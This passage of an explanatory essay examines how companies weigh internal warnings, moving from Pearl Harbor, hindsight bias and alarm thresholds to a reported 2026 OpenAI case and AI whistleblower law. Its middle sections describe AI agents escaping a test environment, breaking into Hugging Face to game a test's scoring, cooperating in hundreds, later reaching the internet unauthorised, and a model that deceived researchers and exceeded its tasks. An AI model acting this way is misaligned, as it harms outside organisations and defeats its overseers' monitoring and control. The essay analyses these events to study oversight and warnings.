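Safety test scores can help show whether a company is improving if researchers allow for general ability. They could predict a model's safety score from its ability, then check whether the company's successive models beat their predictions by a growing margin. Wang and colleagues made a one-time comparison of this kind with models from seven developers. After they adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, the developer's identity still accounted for about a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios,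 and for more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Each developer contributed only a few models, and the comparison can't show what caused the differences. But it suggests that safety depends on more than general ability, and that repeated comparisons could show which companies are improving.

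## Is it reasonable to discount most warnings?

The managers who overruled Boisjoly at Thiokol and those who left Miller's e-mail unanswered at Uber look careless partly because we now know which warnings mattered. At the time, a manager may see such a warning alongside dozens of others, most of them about harms that will never occur. Discounting them all could then be a sensible policy, even though it occasionally goes badly wrong.

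### Pearl Harbor before the attack

The classic study of this problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which examines the Japanese attack on the American fleet in 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, yet the attack was a surprise. Wohlstetter distinguished *signals*, the information that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, the much larger mass of information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Officials had plenty of signals but could not pick them out. Before the event, Wohlstetter wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

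Some of the competing warnings were also correct. Navy analysts thought Japan would probably strike Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies, and Japan invaded Thailand and Malaya at about the same time as it bombed Pearl Harbor.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) reconstructs the odds as analysts might have seen them in late November 1941. It estimates a 9.5% chance that Japan's aircraft carriers would attack Oahu next and an 85.5% chance that they would attack Manila Bay in the Philippines. On those odds, it would have been reasonable to bet against an attack on Pearl Harbor.

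From 27 November, American listening stations heard nothing from the carriers. Analysts reported no sign that the fleet was moving, which readers could easily take to mean that it was at home. Under Blum and Paté-Cornell's assumptions, a fleet in the open Pacific was as likely to be silent as one in home waters, and four times as likely as one near Japan's island bases, where ships used their radios a lot. The silence therefore could not show whether the fleet was in the open Pacific or at home. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose their numbers knowing the outcome, which may have made the attack look more predictable than it was.

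### What people think they would have known

Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls wanting to separate this distortion from what people really learn when they find out what happened. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage, while others were also told that one of the outcomes, which varied by group, had happened. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21%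 and 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students who were told an outcome rated it more likely than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

This alone doesn't prove that the students made a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. So in the second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. In the third, students guessed how others who hadn't been told the outcome had answered, and these guesses were 8.7 points higher for the reported outcome.

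The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats. Someone investigating an accident could likewise give too much weight to a sentence in an old memo, and conclude that managers should have noticed it when nobody had reason to at the time.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the study, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. A bias of around ten points could make a reasonable gamble look negligent, but it can't explain every criticism. Thiokol's engineers objected to the *Challenger* launch before it happened, and the temperature data that supported them already existed.

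### When a 17% chance is enough

Suppose people raise 200 concerns about an AI company's products in a year, and five are real, meaning that serious harm will follow if the company does nothing. A review flags 80% of the real concerns and 10% of the others.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 19.5 | 23.5 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 175.5 | 176.5 |
| Total | 5 | 195 | 200 |

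Only 17% of flagged concerns are real (4 out of 23.5). The review is fairly accurate, but real concerns are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. A manager who dismissed every flagged concern would be right 83% of the time. Most flagged concerns would be real only if the review flagged less than about 2% of the harmless ones.

But a manager can be right 83% of the time and still have a bad policy, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply a standard rule from weather forecasting to Aesop's fable. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent:

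p > C/L

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering an alarm costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The villagers should therefore run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if almost nine in ten alarms are false, but in the fable they gave up after two or three false alarms.

For a launch where delay costs $50 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the threshold is 5%, so 17% is enough to justify delay. Delaying over all 23.5 flagged concerns would cost about $1.2 billion and prevent $4 billion of harm. But a company that bears only a tenth of the loss would save itself $400 million, and its threshold is 50%, as in the launch rule given earlier. Its managers could truthfully say that most warnings are false, but delay isn't worthwhile for the company because other people would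 bear most of the loss.

The threshold also depends on how much harm a delay prevents. If waiting prevented only a quarter of the harm, society's threshold would rise to 20%, and 17% would no longer be enough. A sceptic who thinks a warning is probably true but the proposed remedy wouldn't work can therefore have a good case.

A second review can help more than arguing about the first. If another team with the same accuracy checks the 23.5 flagged concerns, it will flag 3.2 real ones and about two false ones. A concern that both teams flag is real 62% of the time, which is above even the company's threshold. A concern that only the first team flags is real about 4% of the time, just below society's threshold. These figures assume that the teams make mistakes independently, and the second review adds little if they share a blind spot.

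False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that fewer people respond when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, forecasters do best by warning only when the probability is above about 58%, even if precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss. Britain's weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. But Roulston and Smith assumed rather than measured how listeners would respond. Raising the threshold also helped little when events were rare and listeners were very intolerant of false alarms. Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving the probability itself, so that each listener can apply their own threshold.

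The rule becomes hard to use when the possible loss is enormous. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that putting Oahu on alert would do one hundred-thousandth as much harm as a successful surprise attack. That puts the simple threshold at 0.001%, far below their 9.5% probability. But almost any rumour would then have justified an alert, and a fleet that is always on alert can't train properly. They also say they based these figures only on their own sense of history. Similarly, if someone counts human extinction as the possible loss from AI, almost any probability justifies a delay, so a decision-maker can reasonably ask what evidence supports that probability.

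Asking for evidence is different from waiting for certainty. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military planners who count on a clear warning can cause disaster. The lesson of Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor was that planners must "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it", although the study can seem to excuse the officials of 1941.

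### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

People who accuse AI developers of crying wolf often mention GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in early 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, so it released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse the risks and benefits.

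In August, OpenAI (2019) planned to release the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the current version changed its mind. It released the model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare" was justified, according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

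The November finding is weaker than it sounds, because it came out with the full model and so described only what people had done with the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, no major campaign of abuse using GPT-2 has become public since, so the fears about this particular model look exaggerated. The delay did OpenAI little harm, because it wasn't selling GPT-2, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify waiting a few months. The greater harm may have been that people took later warnings less seriously.

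OpenAI also predicted that the problems would grow as models improved, and that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once the output became more reliable. These predictions have held up better. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. In 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, which was far more serious, but OpenAI had not stressed that danger in 2019.

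The 2019 warning was roughly right about the direction but too early for the model it concerned. However, anyone can defend a failed warning by calling it early, and if the warning had no date, they can keep doing so indefinitely.

### Right about capabilities, right about harm

The wider dispute is about whether people who warn about AI have earned more trust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI can transform society and still leave people time to adapt, because new methods must be turned into products, and organisations must change how they work before those products have much effect. Factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive with electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around production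 lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They do not claim that AI is harmless, and one of their examples is a sepsis-detection tool that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals while overwhelming doctors with false alerts. But they argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

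Others have become more willing to listen to people who gave early warnings. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference where many people were worried about superintelligent AI, and dismissed the idea partly because it was weird. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj recounts that Matthews admitted in 2026 to having been wrong.

On capabilities, the people who expected rapid progress have a strong case. An AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which few people would have thought likely in 2015. But a forecast that AI will become powerful is different from a forecast that it will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The two are connected because the catastrophe requires the capability:

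P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if AI is powerful)

Suppose a sceptic in 2015 saw a 10% chance that powerful AI would be built and a 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it were, which gives a 2% chance of catastrophe overall. If the sceptic now accepts that powerful AI is certain, the overall chance rises to 20%, even if the second estimate stays the same. People should therefore take the danger much more seriously if those who warned of it were right about capabilities, but that is only weak evidence for any particular estimate of how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe.

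Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The Hugging Face breach counts against this because it began in OpenAI's own testing, not with a customer. However, the breach was limited, and people stopped it.

People can call for strict rules on models of a certain size without predicting that such a model will cause a disaster, just as they can buy insurance without predicting a fire, yet critics also sometimes count these calls as failed predictions. However, some advocates proposed strict rules for models no larger than ones companies had already released without disaster, and it is reasonable to trust those advocates' judgement less on where to set limits.

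Being right about AI's power also did not always make the world safer. Henryaj points out that people worried about AI, including Amodei, helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful and showed how reliably models improve with scale. This work may have sped up the technology they feared, although henryaj concedes that others might have done it anyway.

### What makes a warning easier to credit

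Decision-makers can't investigate every concern equally, but some warnings are much easier to check than others because they name a mechanism, which tells people what to look for. In March 1941, two air commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without warning from intelligence. Martin added in August that a successful defence would depend on finding the carriers before they launched an attack. A commander who took this seriously would have known to send out search planes and not to be reassured by the carriers' radio silence.

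A reproducible test can serve as the second review in the example above. If a warner publishes the steps that make an AI agent leak a customer's files, a sceptical manager can have another team follow them. The company can also rerun the test after a repair. If publishing would help attackers, the warner can share the steps privately with the company and an independent tester.

A deadline lets everyone see when a warning has failed. The warner should also state the conditions. For example, the warner might predict that someone will steal data through an agent within a year if the company releases it without a limit on file access. If the company adds the limit and no one steals data, the warning has not failed.

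The warner's record of accuracy matters too. Suppose a good warner's alarms are real half the time and an ordinary warner's are real 17% of the time. The good warner is then about five and a half times as likely as the ordinary one to have a record of three real alarms out of six. But the record has to include forgotten alarms, and any assessment of it should account for the probabilities the warner gave. Someone who gives a 17% chance of harm each time should see no harm follow in about five cases out of six.

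Many insiders will have no track record of accurate warnings, because they give only one serious warning in their careers. No one can build a track record of predicting human extinction, either. But people who warn about the largest dangers can publish smaller predictions that follow from the same reasoning before testing begins, such as how often the next model will try to escape its test environment.

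## What happened when OpenAI's staff warned about model testing in 2026?

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives a warning that was fairly easy to check. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, so it could neither gauge what the models could do nor keep them secure. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) made the exchange public on 29 September, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

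The newspaper saw the e-mails but did not name the employees. Other parts of the story, including the claim that OpenAI took no extra precautions after the e-mails, come from what staff told its reporters. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and said the company ignored them or acted too slowly. They also said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions.

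OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and acts immediately when outside researchers find a flaw. He also conceded that the company needed to improve faster. As reported by 凤凰网, his reply did not dispute the e-mails or explain the executives' answer.

Some outside researchers disagreed that OpenAI acts at once. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI first objected to the firm's methods, but Stuckey later apologised and the company paid a $6,500 reward. In September a non-profit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose users' private chats. No one acted on the report until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, after which OpenAI fixed the flaw. Even a warning with a demonstration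 may need to reach the right person before OpenAI acts.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people there could raise concerns and disagree openly until the three were dismissed. Executives can let people object and still keep to the schedule, so both accounts can be true.

### From the first signs to the disclosure

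OpenAI also missed warning signs that its own staff had seen. In late May an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July, after agents' activity had disabled an internal service, the security team opened an investigation. Its leaders did not know how significant the earlier messages were. They repaired the service, and the company resumed its tests.

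Over the following days OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which stated that AI agents had carried out the attack. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model the agents ran on.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were behind the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its security team to the agents. The team linked them to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, about a week after the worst of it, and OpenAI announced its responsibility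 the next day.

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the answers to a test. On 26 August it published a fuller report, alongside one by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

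The outside report therefore corrected the company's first account of the motive, but it could not cover much about the people involved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied how the models behaved. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The e-mails and the signs from May fell outside those dates, so the agents' actions are the best-documented part of the case and the executives' reasons for rejecting the warning are the least documented.

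OpenAI's later statements strongly support the two employees' warning about monitoring during tests. The company acknowledged that the monitors it used on many training runs were not running on the tests that went wrong. It also said that its August system, had it been in place, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the breach. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody had understood what the team saw in May.

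The link between the e-mails and the breach is also uncertain. The executives wanted to hurry tests of models due for release, but the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. The public record doesn't show whether the employees were describing the tests that failed or a weakness in all of the company's testing.

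### Two pauses and a cancelled model

On 19 July OpenAI began to stop the tests that had led to the attack. It locked away the prototype and temporarily barred its strongest research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirmed the pause and reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August.

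The new rules addressed the employees' complaint. OpenAI required monitoring in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. When the monitoring system raised its most serious alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company also isolated its tests more strictly and wrote clearer rules on who could stop a run.

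A second decision had a different cause. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back its next model, Astra, because of how well it did in internal hacking tests. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities.

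OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI released it with stronger protections, as its policy allows. Six days later, the company updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, to caution that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

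Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had welcomed the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the aim should be to give developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than impose a fixed delay. By that measure, the first pause was too short. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be training offline reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's case for the run's safety had assumed that this could not happen, and that its monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company then found earlier unauthorised connections that it had missed. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

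OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again.

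Three days later, news outlets reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Citing The New York Times, Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that OpenAI cancelled the model because it had not met safety standards. These reports describe the kinds of failure but not how often they happened or what result would have been good enough.

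On the scale of outcomes used earlier, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a withdrawal, though customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

### Which link did the work?

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Kept testing on schedule | The two employees' e-mails |
| 5 to 8 July | Repaired a service and resumed tests | An outage that agents had caused |
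| From 19 July | Stopped the tests, then paused some training for two weeks | An internal alert, which staff then connected to Hugging Face's disclosure |
| 7 August | Held back Astra | Internal tests of its hacking ability |
| 25 September | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Another escape, on 20 September |
| 28 September | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (date of the reports) | Internal tests of its behaviour |

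No one has identified any change that the e-mails caused. Their publication didn't cause the changes either, because the newspaper ran its story the day after the last decision in the table. The warning may have helped later, if people at OpenAI remembered it when deciding what to fix, but no document or source supports this.

Hugging Face's involvement probably had a large effect on OpenAI's response. OpenAI's own alert would have uncovered the agents anyway, since by 19 July they had also broken into part of its research network. But OpenAI had already treated one outage as a technical fault and resumed testing. This time the breach had harmed another company, which had its own records and had already told the public and the police, so OpenAI could hardly have treated the breach as an internal matter once it knew. How OpenAI would have responded to a breach that harmed only itself is unknown.

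Publicity had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed than on what it deployed. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other executives wanted to know how the models had reasoned. OpenAI had said on 21 July that it would share more when its investigation was complete. Three days later, under this pressure, it promised a full technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). By 29 July it had brought in the outside investigators.

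Politicians responded publicly but put little legal pressure on the company. *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, shows him citing the hacks to press for a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The bill has still not passed. President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI may have hoped to head off stricter rules, but nobody was forcing it to cancel a model.

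The tests are the most direct cause of both the Astra delay and the cancellation. The cancellation seems to have begun with a warning from inside the company. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI said it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI insiders gave two warnings within one year, and only the later one stopped a release.

Several things had changed in between. The researchers could show what one particular model had done, while the e-mails had described a missing precaution. The breach had made it much harder for an executive to believe an escape was unlikely, so p in the launch rule was higher. Another scandal so soon after the first would also have done more damage. And OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than a month, so it had less to lose by skipping an improved version than it would have had by going without a new model altogether. One case can't show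 which of these changes was decisive, but it suggests that test results have more influence once a company has been publicly embarrassed by ignoring the same kind of danger.

### Why this incident drew so much attention

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", meaning a real but limited incident that shows a larger danger is possible. One of the outside investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and feared it "might be the last one we get".

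Yet specialists were already familiar with much of it. METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had described agents escaping test environments to cheat on their tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. No company had stopped training because of those reports. If people reacted to the facts alone, the earlier incidents should have caused at least some of the alarm.

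The difference may lie in who was harmed and who found out first. When an agent cheats inside its developer's own computers, the developer decides how serious that is and usually discloses it in a long technical document. Here, a separate company was attacked, kept its own logs and announced the attack before the developer knew its agent was responsible. The story was also easy to follow, since most people understand cheating on a test. The attack gave people who had read METR's report little reason to think escapes were more likely than before. But customers, legislators and journalists now knew about them too, which makes it harder for a company to carry on.

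Some aspects of the incident were new. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. Even someone who already expected single agents to cheat could learn something from hundreds of them cooperating.

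Some people thought the reaction was hype that OpenAI had encouraged. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called the July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The announcement partly supports his view, since it describes the models' hacking skills as state of the art and encourages other companies' security teams to apply for access. As Klonick argued, a story about unstoppable machines can also distract from a badly guarded test.

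But a publicity stunt doesn't explain well why OpenAI then halted training twice and gave up a product it had been about to launch. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* made the opposite complaint about the company's August report. It found the report corporate and short of new details, with almost none of the models' own reasoning and none of the employees', and argued that the company was treating a deep problem as routine. The breach was real, even though the July announcement may well have described the models too excitedly and the August report may well have said too little about the people.

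Platformer's writer worried less about hype than about how few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. If companies had been doing this in May, someone would have been responsible for asking what the agents' messages meant.

### How well the earlier explanations fit

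Time pressure has the most direct support, because the executives reportedly gave it as their reason. It is less clear that they were in a race as Armstrong and colleagues model it. Companies may hurry a release because they fear a competitor, but also because they made a promise to customers or are impatient. OpenAI's later behaviour does not fit a strict version of the race model well, since it slowed down in August without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In mid-September it said it did not believe the industry could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). But it still released Astra in under four weeks, so competition may have shortened the delay without preventing it.

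The account of connected systems fits the breach itself very well. The agents were supposed to work separately, and the danger came from their contact with each other. The people who saw the signs in May and the people who handled the outage in July each knew part of what was happening, like the staff at Knight Capital. As at Knight, an ordinary precaution would probably have helped. OpenAI already had the monitors but had not switched them on for these tests.

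Normalisation of deviance is harder to establish. OpenAI wrote in its report, which Forlini covered, that it had patched the vast majority of the cheating it had observed in training. A company that keeps finding and fixing small cases could easily come to see cheating as a nuisance, as NASA came to see eroded seals. The quick return to testing in July also looks like normalisation. But staff complained in the e-mails that a precaution was missing, and there is no public record of an earlier, stricter rule from which OpenAI drifted, so it may have taken the same risk from the beginning.

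The executives may have had reason to discount the e-mails. They may have received many other safety complaints, most of which came to nothing, and nobody outside the company knows how many. But the cost of monitoring can be roughly compared with the cost of the breach. OpenAI says monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If the executives had seen only a 10% chance that monitoring would save them such an investigation, the expected saving would have been $0.4 million to $1.5 million, enough to pay for monitoring tests that used $2 million to $7.5 million of computing.

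That leaves out the training pause, the damage to OpenAI's reputation and the harm to Hugging Face, all of which strengthen the case for monitoring. It also leaves out the time needed to set up the monitors, which the executives said they didn't have. Refusing could have looked sensible from the company's own point of view if the setup would have delayed a major release by several weeks, but it is hard to defend if the setup would have taken only a few days. The e-mails or the executives' full reply might show how long it would have taken.

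Absorption only partly describes OpenAI's response in the months after the breach. The company adopted its critics' language, invited outside investigators with a narrow brief, and brought the victim of the breach into a programme for trusted customers. But it also made monitoring compulsory and gave up a release, which a company that merely absorbs a warning does not do. The new rule has not yet been tried in the conditions under which the old practice failed, with a launch date close, monitors holding up the tests, and no recent disaster to make executives cautious.

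## What does speaking out cost, and does legal protection change outcomes?

The New York Times withheld the names of the two OpenAI employees whose e-mails it had seen. People who warn under their own names can lose their jobs, as the BART engineers did, or money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, risked nearly $2 million.

### An agreement nobody could mention

Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI had paid him partly in equity that had *vested*, which normally means an employee can keep it after leaving. But OpenAI's documents let the company cancel the vested equity of any departing employee who did not sign a release within 60 days. The release included a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement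 lasted for life and barred people from revealing that it existed.

That secrecy made the agreement hard to expose, because people who had signed it could not describe it. Kokotajlo refused to sign. In May 2024, Vox published the terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to cancel equity, which he said the company had never carried out. Within a week, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and began releasing former employees from the agreements. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit the media coverage for the change and say that the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection".

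OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing the threat. It said it had never carried it out, and keeping it could have made it harder to recruit researchers, who were now reading about it. The reversal left former employees freer to speak but did not delay or change any of the company's products.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have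 failed.

A company has some reason to resist that final request, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed and might reveal trade secrets. But a company that refused it could keep a warning private by never finishing its review.

### A resignation that 100 million people saw

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

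Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He said he therefore had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. A law against retaliation would not have protected his Anthropic equity, because he lost it by resigning.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. His warning was therefore a well-placed insider's forecast and did not disclose a specific failure that someone could check or fix.

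Coxon later explained his disagreement with Anthropic's leaders in an online Q&A, which 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) summarised. He said they had largely started the latest race to build self-improving AI, because they thought one was inevitable, and were too suspicious of China and the US government to believe that negotiations could work. Amodei had recently told CNN that if the company moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology.

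Neither company commented immediately, but Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council alongside others who had recently left leading AI companies. He said companies did not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers had not given them (AFP, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

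The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies' representatives to quantify the risk of the worst outcome. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company welcomed "smart regulation" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Dwyer accepted the most important part of Coxon's warning but gave the council no number to hold OpenAI to.

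The effects so far are mostly political. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report in which anonymous sources said three senators were working on an AI safety bill "motivated largely by" Coxon's resignation. But a few days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. By early December, Congress had passed no law on the most capable models.

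Coxon may also have made it easier for the heads of the four leading companies to endorse a slower pace days later, but Amodei gave other reasons. On the scale of outcomes used earlier, Coxon's warning has produced public statements, but no company has attributed a deployment decision to it.

### When the danger breaks no law

American employers can generally fire people for any reason that the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid firing someone for certain kinds of reports, usually reports that somebody has broken the law. This is a problem for people who work on AI, because a company can often legally release a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

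A federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Sayidali and colleagues note that private-sector protections generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of legal violations. New York is an exception. If someone at OpenAI had foreseen the escape from its tests and told a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

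Legislators can close this gap by protecting people who report danger, or by making the dangerous conduct illegal so that existing protections cover reports of it. The main laws and proposals combine these methods differently.

| Law | What people can report | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
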